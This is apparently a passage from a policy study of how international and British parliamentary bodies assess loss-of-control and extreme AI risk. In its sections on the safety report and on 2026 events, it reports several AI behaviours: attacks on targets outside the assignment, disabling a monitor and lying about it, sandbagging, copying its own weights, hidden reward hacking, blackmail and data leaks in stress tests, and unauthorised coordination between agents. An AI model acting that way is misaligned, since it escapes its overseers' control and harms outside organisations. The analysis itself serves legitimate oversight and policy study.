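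The AI Security Institute, which supplies the report's secretariat, also tests models for the British government. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated that the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. The 2026 edition had given about seven. The difference compounds quickly. If the length starts at 30 minutes, then after *t* months it is

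H(t) = 30 × 2<sup>t/d</sup> minutes

where *d* is the doubling time. Reaching eight hours takes four doublings, which means 28 months at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one. Neither rate has to continue, and a model that fails one time in five still needs supervision.

The institute's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cover its behaviour as well as its skill. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that the eventual victims trust and install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The tests were simulated and OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off, so the figures do not show how often the public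 version would do this. Even so, the behaviour is hard to classify in a scheme that puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

### Tests of deception and evasion

Active loss of control has caused no past disasters to count, so Bengio and colleagues rely on laboratory tests and theory. They define the relevant capabilities by their observable effects. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system is conscious. This avoids de Ganay and Gillot's digression on Searle's Chinese room.

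The tests have found early versions of several of these capabilities. When researchers told models to reach a goal at all costs, some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. Other models scored lower on tests of dangerous skills when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Some have written in their reasoning before answering that they are probably being tested. In at least one study, a model copied to another server what researchers had presented as its own weights.

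The evidence on more ordinary faults may matter as much. Models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, and when researchers penalise this, some models keep doing it in ways that are harder to spot. In another experiment, human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right without improving the answers. Metzinger warned the European Parliament in 2018 that engineers should be careful about what they reward, and these results are close to what he feared.

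The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the skills an AI needs to replicate autonomously. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the other skills, and they could not reliably pass cloud-computing companies' identity checks. AI agents also lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from surprises. The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, that the relevant skills are improving, and that the timing is uncertain.

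This counts as an assessment of the present risk. For future risk, the International AI Safety Report mostly describes expert opinion. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report explains that the two sides disagree about future capabilities, how future systems will behave and how people will deploy them, but it doesn't indicate how many experts are on each side. GAO's 2018 assessment had the same defect when it referred to "some observers", though the International AI Safety Report at least provides references, so readers can find out who the experts are.

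### Research on extreme risk and its critics

The loss-of-control chapter takes much of its structure from earlier research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them. It also gives assessors a threshold, counting harm as extreme when it is on the scale of, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

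*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, went further and made recommendations to governments. It called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also recommended policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. This is one answer to the evidence dilemma, because legislators can agree on the response before they agree on the forecast. Bengio, who chaired the international report, was the paper's lead author, and Hinton and Russell were co-authors, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of the paper.

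Critics have attacked both the experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had read human traits into the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work that builds a dramatic scenario, reports that a model behaved badly in it, and gives little idea of how the model would have behaved under a different prompt.

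This is a fair criticism of several of the tests above. Telling a model to reach a goal "at all costs" is close to telling it to ignore other rules. The criticism applies less to results like those for Astra, where the institute counted how often the behaviour occurred over repeated runs and compared that with another model.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and think that familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions can keep it under control. They distrust policy based on estimated probabilities of extinction and prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of shock. The report's 2026 edition has a chapter on resilience that covers measures such as DNA-synthesis screening and offline backups, but it acknowledges that evidence on how well these work for AI is sparse. Narayanan and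 Kapoor's argument for limited permissions leads to much the same rules as the condition about deployment environments.

### Scenarios and forecasts

For the longer term, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios that they worked out with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Each describes AI in 2030 and has a historical parallel:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Parallel |
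|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some hours-long tasks fast, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for structured work | The search for new antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long digital tasks | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and revise their own plans | The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing after 2000 |

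The last of the four scenarios is close to AGI, which the glossary defines as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The International AI Safety Report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. That is honest, but it leaves planners unsure whether "plausible" means one in three or one in fifty.

The International AI Safety Report does give numerical estimates in some places, including a pilot survey in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Neither group can show that it is right, but these figures are more informative to a legislator than "experts disagree", because they show roughly how far apart the groups are.

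*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Negele, Juijn and colleagues for the research institute RAND Europe, gives a date range for AGI, which Bengio's team avoids doing. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources, combined expert forecasts with a check on whether chips, data or energy would run out, and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They advised the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for it. A date range is easier to act on than the four scenarios from Bengio's team, but also easier to get wrong. The core of the review covered only publications in English.

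### How the methods compare

The table sets the 2026 edition beside three of the parliamentary bodies.

| | International AI Safety Report (2026) | GAO | OPECST (2024) | TAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | New risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | What Congress requests, divided into subjects that staff can examine | The whole of AI, from copyright to existential risk | What the Bundestag commissions, mainly effects on society |
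| Evidence | Published research, including company papers and work without peer review | Published research, interviews with companies and experts, outside comment on drafts | Hearings, visits and literature, which politicians judge | Research and specialists; opinion polls for extreme risk |
| Forecasts and scenarios | Four scenarios, trends and some expert forecasts | Rare; one unnamed body's forecast about agents | A projection of computing power; AGI ranked above the singularity in likelihood | Possible effects, without figures |
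| Harm that is unlikely but severe | A full chapter on loss of control, with no probability | Brief mentions of company tests and one experiment | Close to setting it aside | Reported as a public fear |
| Conclusions | Findings, gaps in the evidence and hard choices; no recommendations | Options that GAO does not endorse | Eighteen recommendations, none on extreme risk | Possible paths for members to choose from |

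The International AI Safety Report is much stronger on extreme risk than the GAO and Paris reports. It draws on the technical literature, describes what each experiment can and cannot support, and returns to the subject every year. The rapporteurs in Paris had far more room than GAO's two-page spotlights, but they spent a good part of it on transhumanism and never addressed the argument that an AI capable of planning may resist correction. The International AI Safety Report also benefits from looser rules on evidence. GAO wants evidence that is "sufficient and appropriate", and an office that applies such a standard to whether a disaster will happen may have nothing to write. The international report can instead set out what is known and how well it is known.

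A drawback of those looser rules is that Bengio's team works mainly from what companies choose to publish. The report marks industry references with an asterisk, and many appear in the chapters on weapons and control, where the companies know most. GAO sent staff to ask eight developers how they test. It did not judge the answers, but an auditor who works for Congress is better placed to follow up than a group of volunteer scientists. OPECST can summon a minister or the head of a laboratory and question them in public.

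The offices are also stronger when the answer depends on the country. The scientists can explain why an agent's permissions matter, but they don't know which permissions a Dutch grid operator grants or which German law would need to change. And since they may not make recommendations, they can't say whether to act early or late. An assessment office may at least set out the drawbacks of each option and who would bear them.

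Neither method deals convincingly with a harm of unknown probability. GAO's silence on extinction does not help legislators, and neither does a long, careful chapter that ends by calling the likelihood uncertain. The Society for Risk Analysis defines risk in terms of consequences and the uncertainty about them, so both methods could do better without inventing a number. An office could check each year which of the three conditions for active loss of control existing systems meet, and attach a policy option to each condition. Deployment is the easiest condition to check, because an office can ask agencies and grid operators what their AI agents have permission to do.

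## Britain: loss of control enters parliamentary briefings, 2023 to 2026

Members of the British Parliament can get advice on AI from POST and from the libraries of the two Houses, which brief members before debates. Ministers who answer to Parliament run the AI Security Institute, so good evidence on extreme risk is easier to get in London than in most capitals. Parliament's advisers took time to use it. In July 2023 the Lords Library gave existential risk one line at the bottom of a list. Its first full briefing on how people might lose control of AI came in January 2026.

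### The last line of a list

The House of Lords Library (2023) published a long briefing for a debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023. Most of it is about the economy and regulation. It uses the Commons Library's definition of AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. It also cites the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed testing whether a system could learn the jobs that people ordinarily do, from library assistant to roofer. Because these jobs include manual work, a system could fail the test and still be capable enough to outwit governments.

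The Library cites a list of fifteen risks from an article on the Forbes website by the futurist Bernard Marr. Existential risk comes last, after loss of human connection and unintended consequences, and Marr associates it with AGI that surpasses human intelligence. The Library then discusses jobs, copyright and misinformation in elections in more detail but does not return to existential risk.

The Library handled the open letter of March 2023 better. It quotes the letter's warning about loss of control, which the Catalan and European Parliament contributors to EPTA's report left out that autumn. For the opposing view, it cites the chief executive of BCS, the British professional institute for IT, who doubted that every country and company would obey a pause when the rewards for breaking it were so great. That objection concerns only whether a pause would work, so peers who relied on the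 briefing did not learn why anyone thought the danger real or unreal. The Library also left out the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published seven weeks earlier, and did not mention biological or chemical weapons.

In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, gives his five minutes to "the possible extinction of humanity", passing over surveillance, disinformation and the 300 million jobs that Goldman Sachs thought AI might eliminate. He says that forty years earlier, people who talked like this "were called a fruitcake and a Luddite".

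POST published Devyani Gajjar's *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* on 14 December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley summit. It has nine sections on concerns about AI, from energy use to the working conditions of people who label data, but none on extreme risk. "Potential existential risks" appear in an introductory list of harms, with a footnote defining them as risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They appear again in a sentence on why it matters that nobody can see how large models reach their outputs. Gajjar does not explain how this opacity could lead to extinction, or mention that engineers who do not understand a system cannot promise that it will stay under control.

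Gajjar discusses AGI and superintelligence in half a page of a chapter on perceptions of AI, next to surveys of public opinion. Gajjar reports that experts disagree on whether, how and when either can be achieved. In 2023 Microsoft claimed that some new language models had more general intelligence than earlier ones. Other researchers dispute this, and some think that human intelligence and current AI are too different to compare.

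The explainer contains material for a fuller treatment. Ten pages before the passage on AGI, Gajjar reports that developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power at the current rate after 2030, because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of managing so many processors. If AGI depends on scale, such a limit would affect when it might arrive. Gajjar also adopts the government's definition of AI, under which some systems make decisions without the "intent or ongoing control of a human". Members might have wondered what happens when such a system makes a bad decision that nobody can reverse, but the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the explainer.

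POST promised a further note for 2024 on bias and regulation, and it published a glossary of AI terms that January. When the Lords Library wrote about loss of control two years later, the only POST publications on AI that it cited were the explainer and the glossary. POST had probably produced nothing on the subject that the Library could use.

### The Commons committee's twelfth challenge

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, published on 31 August 2023, sets out twelve challenges for policymakers. The twelfth is the "Existential challenge". The committee writes that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if that is possible, governance needs to provide protections for national security.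 The step from extinction to national security is odd, because security services defend a country against its enemies, and an AI system that nobody controlled would threaten those enemies too.

The committee quotes people on both sides. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce on AI models, had warned in the *Financial Times* of "God-like AI" that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said that models expected within two years could pose threats that "kill many humans, not all humans". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange of Cambridge described how AI might help someone develop new biological or chemical weapons or undermine nuclear deterrence. On the other side, Joelle Pineau of Meta said that talk of AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room", and a journalist suggested that what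 sounds like bad science fiction may be just that. The government's white paper called the existential risks of AGI "high impact but low probability".

The MPs took several of these statements from newspapers and newsletters, and did not ask which had the best support. The two-year period in Clifford's statement ended in mid-2025, so it can now be compared with some evidence. In a laboratory trial that summer, beginners with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks of producing a virus than beginners without them. Clifford did not limit his claim to beginners, so the trial is evidence against only part of it.

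Michael Osborne of Oxford told the committee that the predictions of extinction could come true and that the international rules on nuclear weapons offered a model for regulating AI. His fellow researcher Michael Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. If every country understood what the button did, he said, there would be no race to reach it.

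This argument depends on governments agreeing about what advanced AI would do, and they do not. Developers also benefit from every step before the dangerous one, without knowing in advance which step that is, whereas Cohen's button offers nothing until someone presses it. The committee acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that a shared understanding and a system of inspections like those for nuclear weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge.

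The committee had been much more dismissive in its second chapter. It told readers that AI was not magic and did not produce sentient machines that could improve themselves and make their own decisions. In its view, AI was like other technologies because people instruct a model and use its output. Sentience has no bearing on whether a machine is dangerous, as the French rapporteurs' long digression on Searle's Chinese room had already shown, but self-improvement and independent decisions do, and researchers can test for both. The committee had therefore set aside two premises of the argument for existential risk before asking the government, in its fourth chapter, to address that argument.

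Its main recommendation was a short AI bill in the next King's Speech that would at least require existing regulators to consider the white paper's principles. The white paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so such a bill would have done little about a dangerous model in a laboratory.

### A threshold and a forecast from the Lords

At the start of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, the chair said that it would concentrate on how large language models were likely to develop over three years and on "the here and now", according to the transcript on the UK Parliament website. A similarly short horizon had helped to keep loss of control out of EPTA's discussion of elections, but the committee still covered extreme risk.

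In *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords committee (2024) took its scale of harm from the government's National Risk Register:

| | Minor | Limited | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–17 | 18–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Economic damage, in pounds | Millions | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |

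The committee treated these levels as approximate and existential risk as a separate category outside the table. Still, it defined "catastrophic" in a way that officials could apply. The threshold is low compared with the one Shevlane and colleagues had proposed for "extreme" harm, which begins at around tens of thousands of deaths.

The committee expected minor to moderate harm over the next three years, because language models would make existing crimes easier without creating new kinds. For terrorism, it started from a baseline of 93 deaths in England and Wales between 2003 and 2021. Starting from what happens without AI is a sensible way to assess misuse. The committee's reasonable worst case was a rise in attacks traceable to propaganda or weapon-building instructions written by a model.

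The committee then described how a catastrophe might happen. A model could help someone release a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited evidence that models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Later models might also become hacking tools that improve and partly copy themselves. A model connected to the electricity grid, the water supply or a military planning system might also suddenly fail, and engineers would struggle to repair it because they could not see how it worked.

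Such a failure can happen without an attacker or a scheming machine. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, contrasted language models with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. Engineers found the bug behind the 2014 breakdown in British air traffic control within 45 minutes. Stuart Russell told the committee that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models cannot do this for their systems. He thought they were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should have been designing them to be safe from the start.

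The committee concluded that catastrophes causing thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in damage were "not likely within three years", though it could not rule them out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that nobody had spelled out warning signs for an AI catastrophe as people had for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" that deserved sober thought but no panic. If nobody knows which signs to look for, seeing none is poor evidence that a catastrophe is more than three years away. The forecast therefore relies heavily on expert opinion, some of it from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government, and some from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which sell the models.

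The committee described an existential risk in which organisations build hyper-intelligent AI into important systems to gain an advantage, and people then lose control. People might gradually hand over decisions, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Russell agreed that they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He said they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a machine would seem to need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve this.

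The committee judged that existential risk had a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)". It considered it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten.

The committee put no percentages beside these phrases. If "highly likely" means a 90 per cent chance, the committee was leaving a 10 per cent chance of something like human extinction by 2034, which is too high to call remote. It presumably meant much less. Its evidence included surveys in which respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, and the chance of its going extremely badly is 5 per cent (the median answer in the 2017 survey by Grace and her colleagues), the risk would be 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, and "remote" would be a fair word. Both inputs are guesses, but the two readings differ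 by a factor of twenty, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on the problem.

Some of the evidence has also changed since then. Russell identified long-term planning as the missing ability, and on METR's tests the best models have gone from completing tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes to completing tasks that take many hours. Planning a day's programming falls far short of planning to defeat a government, but this progress makes a ten-year forecast from early 2024 look less secure.

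Although its forecast was less urgent, the committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs. It said the institute should then plan safeguards, encourage developers to build systems that are safe by design, and find ways to track openly available models after release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The committee also asked the government for a public register of AI risks. It asked the government only to monitor existential risk, without losing sight of opportunities and more immediate dangers, and hoped that concern about it would decline.

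Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, stressed the opportunities. She urged the government not to miss them out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", as the law firm Burges Salmon quotes her, and warned that Britain could lose out on an "AI goldrush". These remarks did not convey that her committee also wanted urgent work on the routes to catastrophe.

Peers debated the findings in November 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer remarks that a remote chance, but not in the next three years, is "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer". The joke depends on leaving out the committee's judgement about the next ten years.

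### The Lords Library's briefing of January 2026

Fairfax returned to the subject on 8 January 2026 with a short debate, this time about control. His question quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned in October 2025 of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". McCallum said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. It is difficult for a parliamentary library to leave such a warning from a security chief at the end of a list.

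The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate opens by explaining loss of control. Most of the explanation, including the distinction between passive and active loss of control, comes from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The briefing adds that someone might deliberately design an AI system to be hard to control, either to harm other people or to stop anyone from interfering with it. This possibility is easy to miss when malicious use and malfunction are covered in separate chapters.

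According to the Library, loss of control could arise unintentionally if developers set a system an objective that leads it towards goals they did not want. The system might then evade oversight to pursue those goals, for example by lying or by "sandbagging", which means doing badly on a test to hide what it can do. As evidence the Library cites a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. It adds that the researchers were stress-testing the models in a hypothetical company. GAO had mentioned a blackmail test four months earlier without giving this sort of detail.

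The Library writes that "Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control." But it adds that, according to the International AI Safety Report, some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the relevant abilities. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute found that some of these abilities were improving. Nobody knows how fast they will advance or whether AI systems would use them, so experts disagree about when active loss of control will become a significant risk, "if ever". The harm would depend on what the system could reach, and some experts think it could be existential if the AI controlled weapons or financial systems.

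The Library gives no probability or timescale, although the Lords committee offered both in 2024. The International AI Safety Report contained no probability for it to cite. The briefing is honest about the uncertainty, but it leaves peers with little idea whether to worry about the next three years or the next thirty.

Some of the sources are weaker than the text suggests. For the statement that nobody knows how fast the abilities will advance, the Library cites a paper from GO-Science, the government's science office, which consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. By January 2026 researchers had measured how quickly models were mastering longer tasks. Those figures describe general competence and don't directly measure the ability to evade control, but they would have given peers some sense of the pace. For the debate on whether superintelligence is an existential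 risk, the Library cites an article from *Time* and one from *The Economist* of July 2023. It also cites the *Time* article as its source on a campaign to ban superintelligence.

The Library writes that some experts think future autonomous systems could evade human control, citing a government note on AI agents and page 7 of POST's explainer. On that page, Gajjar defines autonomy but does not discuss evasion. The International AI Safety Report shows that the claim is sound, but a reader relying on the footnote would think that Parliament's assessment office had examined it.

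### What the government and campaigners proposed

The second half of the briefing covers policy. Britain had no law specific to AI. Government guidance told regulators that people must be able to intervene in an AI system's operation and potentially interrupt it. Britain had also signed the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but not the one from Paris in 2025. One team at the AI Security Institute was working on ways to stop AI systems undermining control, and another was funding research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Labour had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the Commons committee that she was thinking of specific areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing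 bill".

The Library then lists proposals from four organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, wanted compulsory testing before release and regulators with the power to intervene. ControlAI, a campaign supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on superintelligence. RAND, working on a government commission, recommended that governments agree a shared definition of loss of control, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety proposed keeping autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure and creating off switches that rival countries would operate on matching terms.

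All four organisations wanted more control over AI. In 2023 the Library had presented both the call for a pause and the BCS's objection to it, but in 2026 it included no objections from companies or sceptics to any of these ideas. The obvious objection to ControlAI's proposal is that a British ban would mainly move the work elsewhere if other countries went ahead. Metzinger had faced the same difficulty over conscious machines. RAND's proposals are easier to defend, since a duty to report incidents would be a small burden and would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

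Judged separately for each risk, the five British texts come out as follows:

| Text | AGI or superintelligence | Loss of control | Misuse for mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords Library, July 2023 | Reported, in one line | Reported, through the pause letter | Silent, apart from autonomous weapons |
| Commons committee, August 2023 | Reported, after setting aside self-improving machines | Reported | Reported |
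| POST, December 2023 | Reported | Silent | Reported, in one sentence on cyberattacks |
| Lords committee, February 2024 | Assessed, as part of existential risk | Assessed, as part of existential risk | Assessed |
| Lords Library, January 2026 | Reported | Reported, with a judgement on current systems taken from other bodies | Silent |

The Commons Library has also briefed members, including for a debate on AI safety in December 2025. To place its work in the table, a reader would have to search its briefings on AI safety and AGI for "loss of control" and "superintelligence" and check whether they estimate likelihood.

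### What peers claimed in the debate

Several speeches on 8 January went well beyond the briefing. Fairfax, who said that ControlAI had helped him prepare, suggested that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2030. According to the record in Parallel Parliament (2026), he told peers that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The Library had not used this number, which is one executive's opinion, and Fairfax did not explain its basis. He said of superintelligent machines that "they simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and recommended the film *Ex Machina*. He did not mention that the Library had called it theoretically possible that future systems might undermine control, or that it had said current ones could not.

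He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and work for an international prohibition. A law would need to define superintelligence, and Parliament's advisers had already supplied two definitions. POST describes it as exceeding people's cognitive performance in most domains, while the Library describes AI that could outcompete people in all cognitive tasks. A system might meet POST's definition years before it met the Library's, or might never meet the Library's. Under either definition, a regulator would have to decide whether a system qualified before a company trained it, when nobody can be sure what it will be able to do.

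Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park also wanted to prohibit such systems until people know how to control them. He said that an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer had given "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". He described the extinction statement as recent, although it was more than two and a half years old. His practical suggestions were better. The most advanced AI depends on chips made with a small number of machines, and the chips sit in large data centres, some under construction in Britain. A government could therefore ask who has access to the chips and whether data centres need emergency shutdown mechanisms, without first defining superintelligence.

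Baroness Kidron came closest to the Library's account of passive loss of control. She argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can intervene in time, not because it had suddenly become clever. Her example was the state's dependence on American suppliers, including a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle was sceptical about AGI and said that more and more experts doubted language models would reach it without some kind of physical embodiment. She worried more about relying on AI, which needs electricity and data cables, and described a power cut that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin.

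Some arguments for regulation rested on economic concerns rather than the risk of extinction. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative who wanted AI to help the economy grow, complained that the government's delay left companies unsure what rules to prepare for. On 26 January, in an exchange on superintelligent AI recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer on the government's side asked whether a lack of regulation could hold innovation back.

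### The summer of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face gave Parliament an actual incident to ask about. METR found that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

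These incidents do not quite refute the Library's January statement that AI systems could not undermine human control, since people regained control of OpenAI's agents. But the agents had got around the limits on their test, communicated without permission and attacked a real company, so by August the statement needed a good deal of explanation.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had promised in December to hold Kendall to account over legislation. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, she asked what the attack meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, which reporting requirements applied, and whether the government was confident that developers tested their models adequately before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were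 still enough or the government was considering new legal duties. She wanted answers by 18 September.

The letter contains questions for the government and no conclusions. Questioning the government is a committee's job, but someone independent needs to check a minister's answer about whether the minister's own policy is adequate. POST could do that, and the questions about reporting and testing suit an assessment office well because they concern existing rules and systems.

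The rest of the letter is about Clifford, whom the committee had quoted in 2023 warning about models that could kill many people. He now chaired ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, much of it on AI, and had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing that he could do both. His new job has no bearing on whether the warning was right, but it shows why members need advice on extreme risk from people with no stake in the companies, since few of those who understand the subject stay out of the industry for long.

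On 14 September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Kendall had said she did not have such a bill in mind, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September had listed no bill on frontier AI. Even a comprehensive bill could leave out loss of control. Parliament could act sooner on a much smaller measure, suggested by Onwurah's question about reporting, that would legally require developers to tell the government when their systems escape a test. In July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, RAND had advised governments to consider mandatory reporting.
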